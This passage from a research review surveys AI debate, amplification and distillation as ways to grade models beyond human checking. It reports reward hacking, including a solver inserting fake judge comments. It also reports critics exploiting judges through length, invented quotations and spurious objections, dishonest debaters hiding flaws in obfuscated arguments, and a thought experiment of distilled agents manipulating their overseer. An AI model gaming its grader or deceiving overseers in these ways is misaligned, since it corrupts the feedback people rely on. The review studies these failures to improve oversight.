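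A single policy played both solver and critic, using the same weights. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a short critique. Neither the other role nor the judge could see each role's reasoning. The judge decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled this verdict eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the solver's reward. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Both roles trained at the same time. In a baseline run, the same judge graded the solver without a critic. In a third setup, an exact check against the reference answer replaced the judge. The debate and baseline runs used reference answers only for measurement.

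On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the exact check, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact check. The more important difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more steps, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

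A developer without gold labels would not know when to stop the baseline run, so reaching its 72.6% peak would require perfect timing. The practical advantage of debate is therefore larger than two points. The difference between the peaks is less certain, because it combines three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different settings, and the exact check had only one run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but say this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The resulting slower training could explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

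### Limits on the critic

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

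The critic did not become honest either. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A prompt that asked instead for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

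Training with the reward also overcame a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver's accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but recovered to a similar peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompted aim is easier to train away than a learned one.

One experiment tested whether more debate could make up for a worse judge by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critique now helped, and adding a rebuttal from the solver helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone, though the rebuttal had made no difference to the ordinary judge. The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered in bold type and capitals. The judge nevertheless focused more on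 mathematical details when it saw the rebuttal.

Several simpler remedies failed. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Having the solver write short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. In early tests, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than no critic. This last result suggests that critics help by adapting to the solver's new exploits, which a fixed model would not do even with extra computation.

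Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap between performance on training problems and new ones much more with the exact check than with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks may spread so easily because the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Such a weakness produces systematic errors, which a larger batch cannot cancel.

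### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in which debate raised the solver's accuracy but made reward hacking worse. The critic learned to make spurious objections, and the weaker judge accepted them.

These two outcomes can occur together because the update compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the critic leads the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is nearly useless as a classifier, but correct solutions still receive twice the average reward of wrong ones, so training still favours them. This resembles the finding of Egashira and colleagues that a checker does less damage by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. But the signal weakens as rejection rates approach 100%, and it reverses if correct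 solutions are easier for critics to attack.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they used different problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems in its dataset, and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The word limit on critiques may matter as much, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic also took over when its critiques could be any length.

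### When a critique helps the judge

Training mixes the effect of a critique on the judge with the way both players adapt. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, isolated the effect on the judge without training any of the models. A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its answer unopposed. The judges never saw the gold labels, which came from software tests and hidden solutions.

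The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
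| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are within the margin of error. The first gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

A critic that is better than the judge at solving the problems doesn't always help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and its judge solved 52%, yet the critic didn't help. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two. This rule is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings and the more capable models also happened to be in the ones that improved.

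Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections barely changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections. Rebuttals added nothing, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less compute.

The first condition is hard to meet when a model grades itself. If the policy, critic and judge are copies with the same time to reason, the critic has no advantage over the judge. A developer can create one by giving the critic longer to search for errors, but giving the judge that extra time might work just as well.

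### Human and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can overcome a judge's mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aviation policy in the 1970s. The judges chose between the claims before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

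Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, where one model argued for a single claim, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two claims.

Results for model judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The title draws a stronger contrast between humans and models than these figures support, since GPT-5.2 improved and both models, starting at about 85%, had much less room to improve than the humans. The study does show that a debate can help one judge without helping another.

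Panels widened the difference between human and model judges. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted, but no way of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When panels of similar models discussed their verdicts, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. In the terms of the urn model, the critiques in the panels of similar models seem to have had a negative δ.

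### Flaws that nobody can find

So far the critic's problem has been convincing the judge. In a long argument, it may be unable to find the flaw at all.

A model can quickly reach a conclusion that would take a person an enormous number of steps to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a human can judge may be too long for the model even to write out. Recursive debate handles this by splitting the argument into subclaims and following only the disputed ones, until the judge reaches a question small enough to settle. In theory, this lets a judge with little computing power decide very hard questions, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power and always know which subclaim to dispute.

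Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime chooses a number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the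 honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the error therefore proves nothing. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. Yet each sounds reasonable, and the debater can use any false ones to support the wrong answer.

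Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a large argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge examines 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 2%, so the judge would rarely be able to tell this argument from one with 1,000 correct steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. They saw the same limit for iterated amplification because it also breaks questions into parts.

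Obfuscated arguments cause a different failure from the one in informed oversight, where the policy knows something that the grader doesn't. Here, the policy may not know where the flaw is either, so even a candid policy might be unable to point to it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One model, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

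This moves the burden of finding the error to the prover. If an argument hides a flaw that neither model can locate, the estimator can give its subclaims low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. In a software example, a programmer who submits tangled code has to supply enough tests to show that the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable, and the reviewer no longer has to find the bug.

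Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, and they are. If an estimator gives each subclaim a 99% probability and the subclaims are independent, the implied probability that the whole argument holds is only 37%. The prover would have to show that some of the 99% estimates should have been 100%. An argument that still works if 20 of the 100 subclaims fail does not have this problem. Long mathematical proofs usually need every step to be true, so the protocol may reject correct reasoning unless the prover can find a way to present it that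 tolerates some false subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this. The guarantees assume that the human answers the final small questions correctly, and they cover only the best strategies in the game, which training may not reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the protocol on long-context reasoning tasks that have checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they present their study as one of misaligned incentives.

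### How far debate answers the circularity objection

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a partial answer to the optimisation form of the objection. The judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training, and no gold label affected the reward. Even so, with the critic, the policy took much longer to start exploiting the judge, and accuracy on new problems rose. The researchers did intervene from outside when they noticed that long critiques were winning and limited their length. A developer could notice this problem without gold labels, because a critic that wins nearly every time is suspicious. But it is harder to tell whether a balanced contest is accurate without them.

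The result is weaker evidence about errors that the solver and critic share. In maths, a model can often find a mistake in its own derivation when it rereads it with a reason to look, so many of its errors are effort-limited. But if a misconception is in the weights, such as the misreading of hazard ratios, the critic has it too. The critic may attack a summary that gives the correct reading, and a judge from the same model family could agree with the critic. The critic also cannot supply a missing fact, such as the eleven late deaths, without a source outside the loop.

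A critic that can recognise errors must still convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, this time with gold labels. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it learned slowly. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. Either way, the reward did not fully reflect the critic's ability to recognise errors. As with reasoning judges, a policy that finds arguments that mislead the judge will get more reward by using them.

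Human judges have the same weakness. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The figure may overstate the danger, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, and only one side used tricks. It may also understate the danger, because a language model wrote the tricks to a fixed recipe, whereas training a debater to win would favour whichever tricks worked best.

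Debate is likely to be less reliable on research summaries than on competition maths. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no clear answer, a judge may find it harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning. A critic can still point the judge to the two-year table, but the judge can't settle a dispute over whether the summary gives that table enough prominence by looking it up.

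## What is lost when the amplified grader is distilled

A full check of the forty-page drug report takes more than 600 model calls, not counting any voting or debate. Few developers could pay for that on every attempt in a long training run, and users want a policy that writes an accurate report the first time. Distillation is meant to teach a model to produce in one call what the amplified system worked out over many. Researchers call the amplified system the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

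### Three routes into the weights

The most direct way to distill the amplified system is to train a student to imitate it. The amplified system writes or corrects a report, and training makes the student more likely to produce the same text. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 algorithm worked this way and discarded its decompositions. The student also trains on text it might never have written, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

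In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own reports and the teacher scores them. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each report's score with its group's average and applies the difference to every token in that report. If four reports score 9, 7, 6 and 6, every token in the best one gets +2, including those in any false sentence. The findings of 600 calls therefore reach the policy as a single number. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) calls this an information bottleneck.

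A developer can also train a student grader, which uses less compute, to predict the teacher's scores, then train the policy on those predictions. This adds the student's errors to the teacher's. Liu and colleagues trained small judges on a large judge's scores in this way, and policies hacked most of the small judges.

| Route | What the student receives | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | The finished report | Rejected drafts, subquestions and the reasons for corrections |
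| Reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores | One number for each of its own reports | Which sentences gained or lost marks |
| Training a cheaper grader first | The grader receives reports with the teacher's scores, and the policy receives predicted scores | The checks behind the scores and, for the policy, the teacher's own verdict |

### How much AlphaGo Zero's network kept

AlphaGo Zero provides a clear measurement of what distillation loses. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes its training as repeated amplification and distillation. Given a board position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The amplifier was a search that called the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies. Training moved the network's move probabilities towards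 those of the search, and its win estimates towards the results of self-play games. The better network then guided a stronger search.

After 40 days and 29 million games, progress stopped because the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting its own search. With search, the system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The same network without search was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. If we take the ratings literally, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

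Distillation still greatly improved the network, which had started from random play. But the network's assessment of a position before any search still lacked most of the search's advantage over a professional.

AlphaGo Zero taught itself which moves to choose, and DeepMind (2017) described it as its own teacher. But the rules of Go determined the result of each game, and those results corrected its mistaken estimates of its chance of winning. Nothing similar corrects an amplified grader that overrates a summary, so the model distilled from it learns the inflated score.

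Ord suggests that language models might improve through similar rounds, with long reasoning in place of search. He cautions that this could plateau quickly or need ever larger models to hold each round's results.

### What a single answer leaves out

Researchers tried one round of this in 2024 and called it System 2 distillation, after psychology's term for deliberate thinking. They ran Llama 2 with four kinds of amplification on unlabeled questions. Where they could, they kept only the answers that stayed the same across repeated samples or after a change to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. They then trained the model to give those answers directly. This worked for several tasks, including ignoring a biased opinion in a prompt and judging which of two responses was better, but failed for mathematics that needed step-by-step reasoning.

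A grader can do only a limited amount of computation in a single short answer. Training can store the results of common calculations in the weights, but not a long derivation for every possible problem. A distilled grader may therefore recognise a typical misuse of a hazard ratio but miss an inconsistency that takes ten steps to find.

Distillation can also remove the record of how the amplified grader reached its score. That record might show that claim 212 failed because the cited table gives deaths for adults only. A student model that has learned to output only a score, such as 6 out of 10, provides no specific finding for a statistician to check or a critic to dispute.

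A developer can preserve more by training the student on the reasoning as well as the answer. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), students reached 34.7% accuracy when 20% of their training examples contained full reasoning, and 37.5% when 60% did, though their responses also became longer. *Mind's Mirror* (2023) also trained students on the teacher's evaluations of its own reasoning. On arithmetic word problems, giving the student five evaluated chains of reasoning instead of one raised its accuracy by about five points. Both studies used a separate teacher model, so some of the students' gains may come from knowledge they learned from the teacher.

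Distillation can just as easily lose the disagreement among the teacher's samples. As in training on majority votes, a label that records only the winning verdict omits how close the vote was, so the student isn't trained to be less confident about contested verdicts. Recording the share of favourable verdicts would preserve that information.

Variety in the reasoning can matter even when the final answers agree. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) took majority votes over 30 samples from distilled students. Voting helped on some tasks when students were trained on many unfiltered chains of reasoning per question, but not when they were trained on filtered chains or on only a few per question. Filtering the training data can therefore remove the variation that a later vote needs.

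### Which of the teacher's errors the student learns

A student can also be more accurate than the individual marks it learned from. Suppose the teacher's marks for 100 similar summaries contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. A student that can't predict those errors will learn something close to the average mark, which has a standard error of 0.2 points. But if the teacher also overrates all of these summaries by 1 point, averaging won't remove that error.

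In one System 2 distillation experiment, the teacher was an amplified judge that scored two responses on several criteria before choosing between them. The distilled judge, which gave only the verdict, agreed with a benchmark's reference judgments more often than its teacher did in all eight subject categories. Agreement rose from 63% to 71% in writing and from 62% to 77% in mathematics. A student trained on the original model's ordinary verdicts did worse than the distilled judge in every category, so the benefit did not come from extra training alone. Training used no outside labels, although removing inconsistent verdicts probably helped.

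The student may also learn a method that the teacher usually applies correctly and apply it correctly to cases the teacher got wrong, much as scattered voting errors cancel across questions. So a student can be more accurate than its teacher, but only where the teacher's errors don't follow a pattern the student can learn.

A policy learns a systematic error through the same updates that pass on the teacher's knowledge. Suppose the policy summarises a hazard ratio of 0.7 ten times. In five attempts it writes that the risk fell by 70%, in three that the rate of events fell by about 30%, and in two that the drug had no effect. A grader that shares the common misconception gives the 70% claim a score of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 leaves the wrong 70% claim with +0.5, and both the correct claim and the claim of no effect with −0.5. The resulting updates teach the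 policy that the drug worked, but they also train it to stop giving the correct reading, which it had given 30% of the time.

Selection before distillation can add another error. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's scheme, treats the distillation step as an empirical matter and does not strongly object to it. But it describes a person who runs several copies of an agent and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distilling that process favours agents that quickly find plans that look acceptable. After a few more rounds, the critique suggests, the agents may have become very good at manipulating the person. This is a thought experiment, but Zhou's model showed the early part of the mechanism when it learned to satisfy its own judge without becoming more accurate.

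### Self-distillation and lost uncertainty

Much of the recent evidence comes from self-distillation, where teacher and student are copies of one model and the teacher copy receives something extra. In the on-policy version, the student writes an attempt *y* to answer a question *x*. The teacher copy then rereads that attempt with extra information *f* and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces

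Σ KL(π(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>)), summing over positions *t*,

where *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the attempt up to that point and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student gets a signal for every token and practises on its own outputs.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. After the model writes the code, a user adds that the function should leave out *n*. Given both the code and this comment, the teacher copy lowers the probability of the part that needs to change, whereas a single score would have applied equally to the whole program.

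SDPO used error messages from software tests as the extra information, along with successful attempts at the same problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, which had no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Exact checks decided which attempts were successful, so both settings used outside information.

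*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the programming gain did not carry over to new problems. The original experiment had trained and tested on the same problems, though it held back some of the software tests. When the training and test problems were different, GRPO gained 2.6 to 4.9 points on the unseen problems across three models, while SDPO lost 0.5 to 9.9. On science questions, both methods improved performance in the subject they trained on, but SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

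One cause may be that the student learns to imitate the confidence of a teacher that already has the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 maths problems. Its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe". When the prompt included a full correct solution, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

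They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the ordinary responses, and to 20.2% after training on those written with a solution in view. The short responses did more harm because the model learned from them to write as if no search were needed, when it would later have to find the answer without help.

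*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports a similar fall when models trained on their own correct reasoning with the doubts suppressed. One model went from 13.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2024 and another from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are falls from four correct answers to two and from five to one. Kim, Luo and colleagues provide better evidence that words expressing doubt matter. When they penalised these words during ordinary reinforcement learning, responses became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than under SDPO.

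The range of training problems also affects the result. With up to 128 maths problems, SDPO quickly raised the training score and shortened responses, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that doubt is mostly redundant on familiar, repetitive tasks and becomes useful as problems grow more varied. This would explain why SDPO did well on a chemistry test with six main question types.

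### Models that already reason at length

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason at length before answering. Each model learned from a copy of itself that could see the dataset's full reference solutions. All five students became less accurate on competition maths, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. When limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better, but they lost the benefit of longer reasoning. The teacher copies wrote short responses and stayed accurate because they could see the solution. The students learned to write short responses too, but they had no solution to see when answering.

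A comparison with a larger teacher helps isolate the cause. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that saw only the problem. When that teacher also saw the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm. In one attempt that eventually reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution sharply lowered the probability of "but" where the student was reconsidering. Suppressing such reconsideration may have caused the lost accuracy. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, but Kim, Luo and colleagues' penalty experiment makes it more likely.

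Adhinarta and colleagues, by contrast, found small gains when they tested a similar method on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. The results probably differ because Adhinarta and colleagues trained their student models with reasoning switched off. Kaur and colleagues also found that this avoided the damage.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether the reference solutions helped at all. The student answered without a separate reasoning phase, and the teacher copy either reasoned first or did not. The table shows the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student on three maths competitions, with reasoning still switched off. The student's accuracy started at 19.3%.

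| Teacher copy | With the right solution | With no solution | With another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Reasoning off | 19.5% | 20.4% | 19.1% |

The test in the middle column comes closest to distilling extra computation alone, because the teacher had the same weights and no answers. The original model scored 63.1% with reasoning switched on, so the student recovered about 58% of the difference. That figure is somewhat favourable because the researchers reported the student version with the best test score.

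However, the student had mostly learned to reason inside its answer, not to compress the teacher's computation into a short one. Across the Qwen3 models, students of a reasoning teacher wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. Many also wrote the marker that ends a reasoning phase without having started one.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) got better results by withholding the reference solution from the teacher. The model first learned to revise its own attempts by training on about 6,000 examples in which the revision reached the right answer. This reviser then became the teacher, and it saw the student's attempt and whether the final answer was correct. Correctness was checked against known answers and software tests, so the method still depended on outside information.

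The average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and programming rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the revision training and to 60.3% after distillation. Distillation also roughly halved the length of its responses. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose too, which suggests that the training did more than sharpen the model. Most of the gain came before distillation, though, and the student was not built for long reasoning. When Kaur and colleagues tried a similar procedure on a model that was built for it, the revision training improved performance but the distillation step then reduced it.

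### Whether an inexact copy is safe

Yudkowsky was less concerned about lost accuracy than about what else an imperfect copy might do. He thought the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme was exact imitation. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would share that person's properties, including having no hidden aims. Training a system to pass a test gives no such assurance. A developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but that test would not detect whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send phone signals.

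If the copy is inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was known to differ only in being slightly less intelligent. He would not trust a copy merely because people couldn't tell it from the original, since it could still have any fault that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system able to imitate people exactly might therefore already be dangerously powerful.

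Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he considered it implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He relied on informed oversight to detect harmful side effects, and on reliability, which means finding situations where an agent is likely to behave badly or proving that it won't. If both worked, he expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes but not to work against their overseers. He considered both hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

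The self-distillation experiments give Yudkowsky's argument some support. Kaur and colleagues' student models copied their teachers' brevity and checked their work less, although nobody had intended this. These were losses of competence, which Christiano expected from imperfect copies, but the experiments did not test for hidden aims.

A distilled grader could likewise fail without anyone noticing. If one drug report in a hundred omits a failed trial, the grader could miss every omission and still agree with its teacher on 99% of reports.

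## Whether gains build up over repeated rounds

One round of amplification and distillation can improve a policy even if the distilled copy is imperfect. The larger hope is that a better policy makes a better grader, which then trains a still better policy. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement only if each round depends on the results of earlier rounds and adds to them.

### A model of the loop

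Suppose a policy gets 200 of every 1,000 claims wrong. Its amplified grader can recognise 140 of these errors and shares the other 60. In each round, training on the grader's verdicts removes half of the recognisable errors, and distillation introduces 20 new ones that the grader could also recognise. If *R*<sub>t</sub> is the number of recognisable errors after round *t*, then

*R*<sub>t+1</sub> = *R*<sub>t</sub> − *aR*<sub>t</sub> + *d*, with *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 20.

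The amplification gain is *aR*<sub>t</sub> and the distillation loss is *d*. Progress stops when they are equal, at *R* = *d*/*a* = 40. Adding the 60 shared errors gives the policy a final rate of 100 errors per 1,000 claims. A system like AlphaGo Zero would stall in the same way if its network could no longer learn what its search found.

The table shows invented figures for the policy over five rounds. In the first run, the number of shared errors stays at 60. In the second, it grows by 15 a round as the policy learns to make false claims that the grader accepts.

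| Round | Errors the grader recognises, both runs | Total errors, shared errors constant | Total errors, shared errors growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 90 | 150 | 165 |
| 2 | 65 | 125 | 155 |
| 3 | 53 | 113 | 158 |
| 4 | 46 | 106 | 166 |
| 5 | 43 | 103 | 178 |

In the second run, the policy improves for two rounds and then loses about half of what it gained. A developer who sees only the grader's verdicts can't tell the two runs apart, because the recognisable errors fall from 140 to 43 in both.

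Gains shrink in both runs because *a* is fixed. For gains to compound, the grader would have to catch a larger fraction of errors as the policy improved, or begin to recognise errors it used to share with the policy. Reducing the distillation loss only lowers the number of errors at which progress stops. With *d* = 10, the first run would settle at 80 errors.

### Telling new ability from redistribution

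Accuracy against gold labels on new problems would distinguish the two runs in the table. But a loop that reinforces its own successes needs new correct answers to keep appearing, and accuracy doesn't show whether the next round will have any. If a policy goes from solving a problem in 40% of attempts to solving it in 80%, its users benefit, but it has not found a new answer.

Researchers look for these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

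1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose training raises a policy's success rate on one problem from 40% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average accuracy rises from 21% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the policy can no longer solve the second problem.

A model may be able to solve a problem even if its pass@256 is low. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will all fail about 97% of the time. A high score can also come from wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right number. And the average stays the same if the model becomes able to solve ten problems but loses the ability to solve ten others.

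Counting the answers that change in each direction shows this turnover. A net gain of 20 correct claims could mean 20 corrections and no new errors, or 100 corrections and 80 new errors, one of which might be the dose for children. But answers also change by chance. If a policy solves each problem half the time, two runs over 1,000 problems with no training in between will show about 250 answers changing from wrong to right and about 250 from right to wrong. The developer has to subtract the changes that resampling alone produces.

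Improvement on problems harder than those in training suggests that the policy has learned a method, but it may have learned only to finish its responses, or it may have been able to solve the harder problems before training. These tests all require gold labels or an exact checker, so they cannot be run within a closed loop.

### A perfect checker without compounding

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a training loop whose grader makes no mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model saw two before-and-after examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting names or dates, and had to write a short program that performed it. An interpreter checked the program by running it on examples the model had not seen. In each round, the model attempted new tasks and trained on its programs that passed. No larger model took part, but the interpreter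 supplied outside information about which programs were correct.

The starting model had already been trained on programs with up to three parts. Strozzi tested it on 200 tasks of that size and on 200 harder tasks with up to four parts. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once.

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
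|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the starting model with 8 attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts every time, on both sets of tasks. The average gain at 8 attempts shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. The gain on the harder tasks had seemed to grow slightly in one run, but it did not grow across the four runs as a whole.

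The trained model found solutions to fewer tasks in 64 attempts, although its training data would have suggested the opposite. In that data, the average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

Strozzi also trained a critic to choose among programs that fit both visible examples, and used it only in testing. The critic raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 percentage points, all on tasks where the candidate programs gave different outputs on unseen inputs. These differences became rarer as training went on, so the critic could help less often. In the model of the loop, this means *a* falls from round to round.

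The experiment used only one model, one artificial language and two rounds of self-training. The loop only imitated successful programs and did not reward exploring unusual ones, which Strozzi suggests may be why it never exceeded the starting model's abilities. Still, the experiment shows that removing every grading error is not enough for gains to compound. A loop that grades itself has the same shortage of new correct answers, and its grader also makes mistakes.

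### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

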